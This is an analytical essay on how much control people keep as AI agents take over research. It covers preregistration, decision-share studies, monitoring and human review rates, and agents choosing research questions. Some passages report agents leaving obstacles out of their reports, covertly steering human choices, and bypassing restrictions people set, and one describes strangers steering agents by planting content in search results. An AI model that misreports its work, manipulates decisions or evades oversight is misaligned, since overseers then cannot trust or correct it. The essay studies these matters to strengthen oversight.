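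In the invented example, the team has to decide whether a model that yields when given a reason has caved. The agent can then work out how many conversations it needs and how to calculate the uncertainty.

### Writing the choices down first

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency for estimates to move towards a number mentioned earlier, in 2,430 versions of an experiment. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Because researchers who study the behaviour of AI models can try another prompt or model in seconds for a few cents, she argues that they should preregister their experiments, which means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data.

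Her template requires the exact model, settings and prompts, the rules for excluding replies, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. It also requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Using it would make several of the sycophancy team's open choices part of the goal specification. If the team can't choose between the two exclusion rules, it can register all four analyses and a way to combine them. The report would then show two ties and two opposite results, and nobody could present either version as the clear winner.

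The economist John Horton and colleagues have objected that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, since expense no longer discourages people from searching for a result they like. But low cost also makes it easier for an agent to cheat by trying a thousand analyses, registering the best and then repeating it. Disclosure rules help only if the disclosure is true, so the team still needs a held-out test.

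Who approves the plan also matters. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, the agents wrote their own plans and nobody reviewed them. With a plan, the choices came earlier and were easier to see, but the agents still made them. Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as its plans implied, and its verdicts reversed even when the plan contained a decision rule. A plan gives people control only if they read it, change what they dislike and check the conclusion against it afterwards.

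Reporting norms apply later. *ACORN* (Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) offers a checklist of 17 core and 5 optional items. It covers which agent the researchers used, who made each decision, where people disagreed with the agent, what they verified and how much analytic flexibility there was. The agent drafts the answers from the project's history, and the human authors correct and approve them. This saves time, but the agent may leave out a choice it did not identify as one, and the authors may not notice the gap. The checklist is new, and no study has yet tested whether it improves research.

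Miao and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on anyone's account of what they did. They have many agents analyse the same data, discard analyses that fail review and see where the reported result falls among the rest. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from this set and t is the reported result, the m-value is

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t).

An m-value is like a p-value, but it concerns how a result might vary with other analyses rather than with other data. One human team had reported a strongly negative effect, which had an m-value of 0.03, meaning that about 66 of the 4,392 analyses in the comparison set gave estimates at least as negative. The set cost about $100 to produce.

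The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5 percent of the human teams' results, compared with the 5 percent expected if people chose analyses as the agents did. Miao and colleagues take the excess as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people use sound methods that agents rarely try, as they did with the countries of eastern Europe. An unusual result may even be right, if its author understood the data better than most. A low m-value is therefore a reason to look closely at a result, but not to reject it.

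Vaccaro acknowledges that preregistration takes more planning and may oblige researchers to report analyses they later recognise as poor. She allows staged plans, in which researchers decide in advance what they will change if, for example, a pilot turns out too easy. She also allows other departures from the plan, provided researchers disclose and justify them. A staged plan can cover only what somebody foresaw, so it would not help the sycophancy team if they first noticed from the transcripts that the model lectures its users.

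The team can keep most of this flexibility by registering only the final comparison. It would specify in advance the test conversations, the exclusions, the definition of giving in and the rule for choosing a version, and leave the agent free to explore training methods until the comparison. If that exploration led the team to change its definition of giving in, it could revise the plan, as long as the agent had not yet seen the final test.

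## Who makes the decisions once the work is under way?

A written plan covers only the choices somebody foresaw. Others come up while the agent is working, and people can still make those if they are watching and know when to step in. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on how often people do this. The figures are rough, because both companies sell the agents they are measuring and used language models for much of the counting.

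### Planning and execution

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions after each one, such as reading files, editing code and running commands.

A language model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It classified each one as planning or execution and credited it to the person or to Claude. Planning meant deciding what to do, which approach to take and what would count as done. Execution meant deciding which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

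Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. In this study, planning what to build includes much more than setting the goal. The table sorts some decisions from the sycophancy project roughly according to this division.

| Decision | Likely category | Does the team's paragraph settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bring caving down to 10 percent | Planning | Yes |
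| Fine-tune the model or change its system prompt | Planning | No |
| Stop at 10 percent or keep going | Planning | No |
| Write warm or terse replies for the training examples | Execution | No |
| Test on 100 conversations or 1,000 | Execution | No |

A team that wrote its paragraph and then left would make only one of these three planning decisions, so people in the Claude Code sessions were probably doing more than stating a goal. The percentages don't show when people made these decisions, since someone might choose an approach in the first prompt or change it after seeing results. The table also shows that execution can involve values, as with the tone of the training examples.

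The study counts every decision equally. If a session had ten planning decisions and forty execution decisions, people would typically make seven of the planning decisions and eight of the execution decisions, or 15 of the 50. One of the three planning decisions they left to Claude could still matter more than all 15. A choice that Claude made without mentioning it, such as a default setting, might not be counted.

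Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a person present, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. An agent that works alone for a week is more like those sessions than the ones Anthropic included. Even in the sessions with a person, longer runs involved less human planning. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made over 80 percent of the planning decisions, and about eight when the person made over 80 percent of the execution decisions. People's share of planning is therefore probably lower across all agent work than the 70 percent Anthropic found.

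### What the person knows

Results also depended on how well people knew their subject. Claude rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce would count as an expert.

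A session counted as a verified success if the person appeared to get what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with intermediate or higher expertise. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4 percent for novices and 15 percent for experts. Coding experience mattered less. The rate was about 30 percent for people in software jobs and about 26 percent for people in other jobs.

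Experts also got more work out of each prompt, about 12 actions compared with five for novices. This supports careful specification, since an agent can do more by itself when its instructions are precise. But experts were about twice as successful as novices overall and nearly four times as successful in sessions that ran into trouble, which suggests that knowing the subject also helps people redirect work that is going wrong.

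The link may be weaker than it looks, because Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts. If a session goes badly, Claude has more chances to correct the person, who then looks less expert. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, but this does not remove the problem.

### When a researcher takes a wrong turn

People sometimes make poor decisions during a project, and an agent might make better ones. Anthropic's study of 129 research detours compared models' suggested next steps with the researchers' own, and the best model's win rate rose from 51 to 64 percent in about five months. The detours came from research sessions between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic showed the models only the work up to the detour, while the Claude model that judged their suggestions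 could see how the session had turned out.

Choosing moments when the researcher had gone wrong favours the model. Suppose two equally good researchers each choose well 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. If we look only at moments when one of them chose badly, the other will have chosen well 80 percent of the time and will look far better. Anthropic says that its test is not a like-for-like comparison for this reason. When the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If every moment in research belonged to one of these two groups, a model that won 64 percent of the time when researchers chose badly and 20 percent when they chose well would beat them overall only if they chose badly at more than 68 percent of moments.

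The judging may also have favoured the models, because the judge compared a step it knew had gone badly with a model's suggestion that nobody had carried out.

Neither problem explains the rise from 51 to 64 percent, because every model faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. With 129 moments, each percentage is uncertain by about eight or nine points either way, so chance may account for part of the rise. The models have probably become better at suggesting a way out of a bad decision. A researcher could use these suggestions as a second opinion, but would not know at the time which moments were detours. An agent that objected at every step would often be arguing against a good choice, and the researcher would have to work out which objections were right.

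### What researchers still do at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often agents given research tasks by its staff finish them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

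Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and that alone can change such figures a lot. For example, if agents finish 70 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 20 to 60 percent raises the overall rate from 22 to 46 percent, even though the agents have not improved. The actual agents did improve over those months, but the figures can't show how much of the rise that explains.

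Success also varied with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Some human interventions are therefore probably technical repairs. Fixing a crashed program and telling the agent to give more weight to warmth are both interventions, but only the second settles a question of value. The published rates do not distinguish between these kinds of intervention.

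People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide what to scale up or release. In September, OpenAI reported that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers the company interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage over the agents in coming up with ideas.

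Over the past year, Anthropic staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Anthropic presents this as evidence that Claude's work is getting better. It could also mean that people are checking the work less closely, and the rate of corrections alone isn't enough to tell which. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

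### What scientists want to check

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, draws on interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many were happy to let AI handle large datasets, code, experiment documentation and administrative work. They were less willing to accept the results without checking them. Several compared AI-generated answers with the original publications because they worried about subtle errors and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

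Much of what they wanted to know was about how the agent worked: which sources it had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and which files it had opened. Ai2 concludes that a correct result may still be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent produced it, or if the agent read confidential data without permission. For these scientists, the value of an answer can depend on how the agent reached it, so specifying the goal is not enough. A team could turn some of these wishes into constraints, for example by listing the files an agent may open, but it is harder to write a rule against overlooking a study that nobody on the team has heard of.

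Some of the scientists wanted to keep part of the work for their own sake. An early-career biologist deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another asked whether a correct result was good enough if the researcher had learned nothing from getting it. Improving the agent would not meet that concern, because the researcher wants to have done the work themselves.

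The 17 people interviewed came from a network that Ai2 had built through an earlier survey, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. They also record what scientists say they want, and a busy researcher may check much less in practice.

### Choices and obstacles that agents don't mention

People can't correct a choice if they don't know the agent has made it. The researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed struggled to reconstruct their agents' choices afterwards. They used agents nearly every day, so lack of practice does not explain the difficulty.

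An agent can help by pointing out where a request is ambiguous. Richardson and colleagues argue that current systems only appear to do this, because a model's written reasoning often fails to reflect the computation that produced its answer. But a team needs warnings about the choices it would care about, which doesn't require the reasoning to match the computation perfectly. An agent that has merely learned that careful reports contain a few caveats might warn the team about a rounding rule but not mention that it filled the training examples with terse refusals.

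Agents also sometimes fail to mention that something stopped them from doing what they were told. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In the sycophancy project, an agent that could not find the team's test conversations might write its own and report a caving rate of 9 percent without saying where the conversations came from, so the team would have no reason to check them.

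OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. This is encouraging for people who rely on specifications, because a general rule about reporting obstacles covers unforeseen ones too. A similar rule for assumptions works less well, because an agent that can recognise a missing file as an obstacle may not recognise its own reading of "useful" as an assumption.

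Even when an agent presents a choice, it can influence the answer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites an Anthropic trial in which each agent was covertly assigned to favour one option. People chose that option 86 percent of the time. The size of the agents' influence depends on how often people would have chosen it anyway. Still, a record that credits these decisions to the person would overstate that person's control. The 70 percent of planning decisions credited to people in the Claude Code study would also overstate their control if some of those decisions were approvals of Claude's proposals.

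### How much people review

Agents are producing work faster than anyone can read it, and the amount is growing. By October 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 in mid-August. At their daily peak, more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

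Both companies therefore use AI monitors to look for harmful or unwanted behaviour and pass a small selection to people. *Handoff* works out the size of that selection from the companies' own disclosures. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions went on to further review. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000, which is one in every one to two million of all transcripts.

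These figures cover safety reviews, not the ordinary checks researchers do on their own agents' work, so *Handoff* goes too far when it treats them as the share of all agent activity that people review. The 50 transcripts are not a random sample either, because software first filters and summarises the flagged ones, and a good filter would pick out the worst. But safety reviewers look for misconduct, so an agent that honestly chose a curt training style would not trigger a flag, and only the team could catch that choice.

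Nobody has published a test of how well the human reviewers do. *Handoff* suggests planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. *Handoff* also suggests measuring delays. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. Anthropic says that its reviews almost always take place within a week, but the sycophancy project would be over by then.

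### What an interruption costs

People could catch more if agents stopped to ask more often, but each question takes someone's attention. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck at Anthropic, where by August 2026 agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents, which is itself new work.

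*Handoff* quotes the study as finding that Claude sessions are idle around 80 percent of the time, waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for people causes 80 percent of the delays, which is a weaker claim. In a ten-hour session, the first claim implies about eight hours of waiting for people, while the second implies only 48 minutes if delays total one hour. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, writes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which fits the stronger claim.

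If the stronger claim is right, only a fifth of session time goes on work, so ending all the waiting would make sessions up to five times as fast. That gives companies a strong reason to let agents continue without asking. But Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If nobody needs the model before Friday, an idle agent does the sycophancy team very little harm, while having to switch between four agents is more certain to harm a researcher.

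An agent should ask when the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the team would choose differently from the agent, L is what the team would lose if the agent went ahead anyway, and c is the burden of answering.

In the running example, $100 equals one point under the team's scoring rule. An agent that is unsure only about the audience has a 50% chance of losing 3 points if it doesn't ask, so asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, or $150. If two people would each spend an hour on the answer, at $100 an hour, asking would cost $200, so the agent should carry on without asking.

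If the model will serve people in distress, wrongly assuming that the team doesn't mind curt replies would mean a loss of 47 points. Even a 10 percent chance of that error makes asking the team worth 4.7 points, or $470, so the agent should ask. But an agent that has never doubted its assumption in effect treats that chance as zero, so it won't ask, however large the possible loss.

The agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. It could tell the team that it will allow curt replies unless somebody objects by the next morning, and meanwhile do work that is easy to undo. This saves time but treats silence as consent, which is risky if people tend to accept what an agent proposes. For an expensive training run or a release, the agent should wait for an explicit answer. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested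 the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had one decision to make, and could make it before the change affected anyone else.

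## What steering remains when agents choose the research question?

In most of the examples so far, people chose the research question even when agents made nearly all the later decisions. Some researchers now leave that choice to agents too. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) distinguishes between setting the research area, choosing a specific question within it, and selecting which results to report. In The AI Scientist, researchers named the subfield and picked the most promising outputs. Fujimura set only a broad area, let agents choose the questions, and published all the resulting papers.

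### How the agents find a question

A research agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol running in Codex, chooses the question, carries out the study on a laptop and drafts a paper within 12 hours. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, comments once on the research agent's five best questions. A third, Claude Opus 5.5, reruns the finished study and reviews the draft. The research agent then has two hours to revise the draft. Another copy of Opus 5.5 manages the sessions. Fujimura approves the instructions and provides access to the models.

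The instructions describe in detail how to find a topic but don't name one. The agent first writes down the first three questions that come to mind, which can score at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness. It then lists at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, works out what each one lets people do, and looks outside computer science for judgments that people couldn't make before. From these it writes at least twelve more questions. It revises or drops a question if the study doesn't need the technology, if someone has already applied that technology to the problem, if the answer follows from definitions, or if no public data could confirm the AI's judgments. It scores the remaining questions on impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and picks the one with the highest total.

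This scoring rule specifies values. Suppose one question scores 5 for impact and 3 on the other four qualities, while another scores 3 for impact and 4 on the others. The second wins 19 to 17. If impact counted three times, the first would win 27 to 25. So anyone who uses this procedure steers the agent through the scoring rule as well as the choice of research area, although the agent still gives the scores.

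### What changed when the instructions changed

Fujimura developed the system over 13 trial runs. The table gives three of them.

| Run | Research model | What the instructions said about the area | Candidate questions | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | 9 of 16 about AI models or tools for agents | Unnoticed errors in the tools that coding agents use to edit files |
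| 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | 9 of 15 about computer systems, none about societal problems | How much computing a workflow saves by reusing earlier results |
| 11 | GPT-6.1 Sol | No field, with a hint to use open data on societal problems | 14 of 15 about societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water |

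These runs were not controlled comparisons. Between runs 10 and 11, the model and its environment stayed the same, but Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science, added the hint, named different readers and told the agent not to take its topics from the limits on its own storage and computing. Any of these changes could have contributed. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the agent repeated about half of its candidates between runs 9 and 10, when the instructions about the area stayed the same and it couldn't see the earlier list. In run 11, it repeated none. A proper test would need fairly little compute, because the agent could stop after listing its candidates. Fujimura could run it twenty times with the hint and twenty times without, and keep everything else the same.

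People can also steer an agent by accident. In run 10, seven of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. Fujimura suspects that the agent got these topics from the resource limits in its instructions. If a team studying sycophancy mentioned its $3,000 budget several times, it might end up with a study of cheap training.

Fujimura rewrote the instructions after seeing each result. The managing agent read every finished paper and wrote an assessment, and these assessments led to the next version of the instructions, which Fujimura approved. The agents in runs 12 and 13 chose studies using familiar kinds of technology, so the next version required newer ones. The final area, a new technology applied to a societal problem, can be stated in one sentence, but Fujimura settled on it only after many rounds of trial and revision. This resembles the designers'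 co-evolution of problem and solution, except that an AI system also helped judge the results. The development runs therefore support the idea that a broad instruction can redirect an agent, but not that people can write the right instruction on the first attempt.

### What the agents chose

In the five reported runs, the agents wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment. They took 33 to 72 minutes to choose a question, and nobody gave them research advice. Every run ended in a paper whose numbers the reviewing agent could reproduce.

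The agents' questions covered less of the research area than they could have. Four of the five studies used satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the land that AI models compute from satellite images. One examined whether the embeddings could reveal changes in tree cover, another examined whether they helped estimate changes in the diversity of Swiss crops, and two concerned American wetlands. The fifth study used weather forecasts to estimate the chance that several places would exceed a temperature threshold together. No agent could see another's work, but all five listed the same satellite product among their technologies. Fujimura attributes this partly to the procedure, since few recent technologies have both public outputs and public data to check them against.

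The critic never changed which question an agent chose, but it changed how the agent studied it. In the crop study, the critic pointed out that using the same map to adjust a method and to test it would hide the map's errors, and the agent switched to farmers' declarations. The reviewer mostly found errors in how agents interpreted their results. In one wetland study, scrambled embeddings improved the results about as much as real ones, but the draft still presented the improvement as a finding. The final paper said the study had not established a benefit.

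Two other AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed the final papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They mostly rated the papers as good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, with low novelty and generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they rated the paper's main answer as partly predictable from its study design. Fujimura plans a human evaluation but has not reported one. After seeing three results, Fujimura also departed from the plan for the series by counting an earlier pilot as one of the five runs and cancelling the last run. All five papers are public, but this change makes the series slightly weaker evidence of what the system does without human selection.

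### When many agents choose at once

Agents often converge on similar questions. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas with five agent systems and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same research areas. Anthropic's agents also converged on a few approaches when people did not assign them different directions, although people had already chosen the problem.

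Agents also crowd onto the same projects in AI safety. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment by Averroes Labs in which 120 agents each chose a safety project. Their choices overlapped as much as if they had been spread evenly over about 60 projects. When the agents instead listed options, weighted them by promise and let a random number generator choose, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890. Listing several options and then picking a favourite did not clearly help, because copies of the same model tend to pick the same one.

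In a simplified calculation, 120 agents that each pick at random from 60 equally likely projects cover about 52 different ones, while 120 agents picking from 890 cover about 112. If only the first study of a project has any value, the random draw from 890 is better as long as its projects are worth, on average, more than about 46 percent as much as the agents' favourites. Averroes Labs did not measure how much the draw lowers project quality. Repeated studies also have some value because they can expose errors, so the calculation overstates the waste from crowding.

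Fantl and colleagues then wrote a letter recommending the random draw and placed a link to it in agents' search results. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. The letter tells agents to follow a person's direction if they have been given one, and it worked better as advice than as an order. But the result means that strangers can influence which questions agents pursue. A team that gives an agent only a broad area leaves more room for this influence, whether from helpful advice or from a company promoting its own benchmark.

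### Who sets a field's agenda

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University let large groups of agents choose their own research problems. They gave the agents a short description of a topic or field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making useful progress, but no scientific ideas. One description covered quantum methods for a particular kind of optimisation problem, and another a whole branch of optimisation. In a few weeks, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

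They argue that whoever chooses the problems at this scale sets a field's agenda. If people stop choosing, the agents and the few organisations that can afford the largest runs will choose instead. A developer could spend a few million dollars on a field before releasing a new model, and might solve much of what the field's researchers were working on. Those researchers would then have to look for other problems, whether or not they agreed with the developer's choices.

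This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not measure any effect on a field. A field's agenda also depends on what people fund, read and use, so 45 unread papers would change little. Crowding makes the concern more serious, because several organisations using the same models might choose similar problems without coordinating. Widening the agenda would then require varying the instructions or the models as well as the number of organisations.

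Gusev and Bernal Neira still steered the agents by setting the scope, ruling out some topics and asking for importance over quantity. In some runs, they also described a particular researcher's interests so that the agents could judge what was relevant. Afterwards, they decided which of the agents' suggested topics to turn into papers. They argue that people can stay in control without following every result, much as people decide how to use chess programs that play far better than they do. They say this requires people who can set a run's goals and stop it, and enough experts to check a sample of the work and judge where it should go. It also requires someone to ask whether a result should exist, because a correct method for making a poison could pass a review that considered only whether it was right, new and useful.

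### What it means for Claude to lead

The evidence from AI companies concerns work in which people mostly still choose the direction. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* in November 2026. It divides the transfer of AI research to agents into three components:

- **Execution:** agents write code, prepare data and run experiments.
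- **Review:** agents monitor other agents and check the quality of their work.
- **Decision-making:** agents set research directions and authorise consequential steps.

Execution has shifted furthest from people to AI, and decision-making has shifted least. Review is shifting quickly, since people now read only a tiny fraction of the records that monitoring systems scan.

*Handoff* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which the last column below applies to the sycophancy project.

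| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | The team works without AI |
| 1: Marginal | AI helps occasionally | It improves the wording of the final report |
| 2: Assists | AI speeds up parts of the work, while a person mostly drives it and reviews everything | It drafts test code under a team member's direction |
| 3: Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes decisions and joins the pieces together | It trains each version, while the team chooses the methods |
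| 4: Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The team hands over its paragraph, checks progress and approves the result |
| 5: Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | It completes the project without supervision |

The sycophancy project would count as AI-led even though the team chose the problem, so the 26 percent is not the share of Anthropic's research questions that Claude chose. *Handoff* says in its main text that people still set the higher-level directions and control consequential approvals. This fits the definition better than its summary, which treats the rise as evidence that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. The rise is better evidence that agents are making more of the choices between the request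 and the result.

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. The two models could make the same mistake about what counts as leading.

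Of the work Anthropic measured, more than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, with 26 percent at level 4 and none at level 5. That leaves at least 64 percent at level 3, so modest improvements could quickly raise the share at level 4. This would still be a significant change, because people make decisions along the way at level 3 but mainly supervise and approve at level 4.

An overall percentage also doesn't show where agents are in charge. A figure of 26 percent could mean that agents lead 26 percent of the tasks in every project, with people taking a larger part in the rest, or that agents run 26 of 100 equal projects from beginning to end and lead no tasks in the others. *Handoff* therefore proposes that companies report the level for each kind of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Epoch AI's list includes decisions such as which experiment to run next and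 whether to commit a large amount of computing, so separate figures for these would show much more about who sets the direction of research than the total does.

### Able to choose, permitted to choose

An agent may have the ability to choose a good question or the permission to pursue it, one without the other. *Handoff* treats the transfer as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions without people.

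Fujimura's agents were allowed to choose almost any question within the area. They showed they could find questions they could answer, but not that they could find important ones. By contrast, people kept most of the authority during the development of Atria Dawn. *Atria Dawn* analyses 769 task records from 56 participants. Agents proposed the chosen option in about 55 percent of decisions about methods but only 17 percent of those about goals or scope, and people made the final choice of goal or scope 93 percent of the time. That 93 percent measures who decided, and is only weak evidence of whether an agent could have decided equally well.

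People can also give agents more permissions without meaning to. Many of the Atria Dawn researchers ran agents in modes that skipped approval requests so that long runs would not stall. *Atria Dawn* acknowledges that the limits on what agents could do came from convenience rather than deliberate policy. Agents have also bypassed restrictions that people did set. A written rule against agents starting large training runs therefore gives people control only if the computer system enforces it.

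When agents set the research direction, *Handoff* proposes tracking how much computing power they control and whether they can start training runs or use the tests that evaluate new models. Their computing power and permissions limit the harm a bad choice of question can do. An agent that can only make training code run faster, but can use thousands of processors, has less freedom of topic but much more power than one that can study anything on a single laptop.

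*Handoff* recommends that companies list the decisions that only people may make, and report any case in which an agent makes one anyway. The list could include decisions to weaken the oversight of agents, as well as those about training runs and releases. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for some decisions but has not specified which.

Reserving a decision for people does not ensure that they exercise judgment. *Handoff* suggests testing their judgment with planted flaws too, by counting how many of the flawed proposals they reject. The test would also need sound proposals, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Even then, people might be more careful than usual if they suspected a test.

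### Two readings of the evidence

Setting a broad area may still steer agents strongly. Fujimura's development runs support this, since the agent switched topics from caches to drinking water after a few changes to its instructions. In the Atria Dawn project, most of the agents' proposals were variations on a direction a researcher had already set, and the same agent explored more widely when researchers guided it through their own questions and trade-offs.

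However, an instruction can strongly influence which question an agent chooses and still leave most of the question's value undecided. Suppose the sycophancy team had asked an agent only to improve how the team's chat model treats users. The agent might choose to study sycophancy (worth 60 points to the team), emotional dependence (90) or slow replies (10). The instruction rules out wetlands, but the best of these choices is still worth 80 points more than the worst. If public tests make sycophancy the easiest subject to study, ten agents might all choose it and none would study emotional dependence.

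On the other reading, people end up approving goals that they could not have thought of or cannot assess. They lose much more control in the second case, when nobody can judge whether an agent's question is worth pursuing. A hospital that funds a surgeon's idea for a trial may never have thought of it, but it can still ask experts whether the trial would help patients. *Atria Dawn* warns that people could be reduced to reviewers who can only say "yes", because their own knowledge limits what they can ask for. The warning is about the future, since agents in that project supplied only a small share of the goals. Gusev and Bernal Neira came closer to the problem, because they could not review the output as fast as it arrived, even though they had chosen fields near their own work.

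Fujimura's records suggest that a practical time for people to step in is after about an hour, when each agent had a list of candidate questions with scores and reasons but still had most of a working day's research ahead of it. A person could choose from that list with little effort. In the last run, the second-best candidate was whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped this question because it could not get access to the software. A person might have asked the developers for permission.
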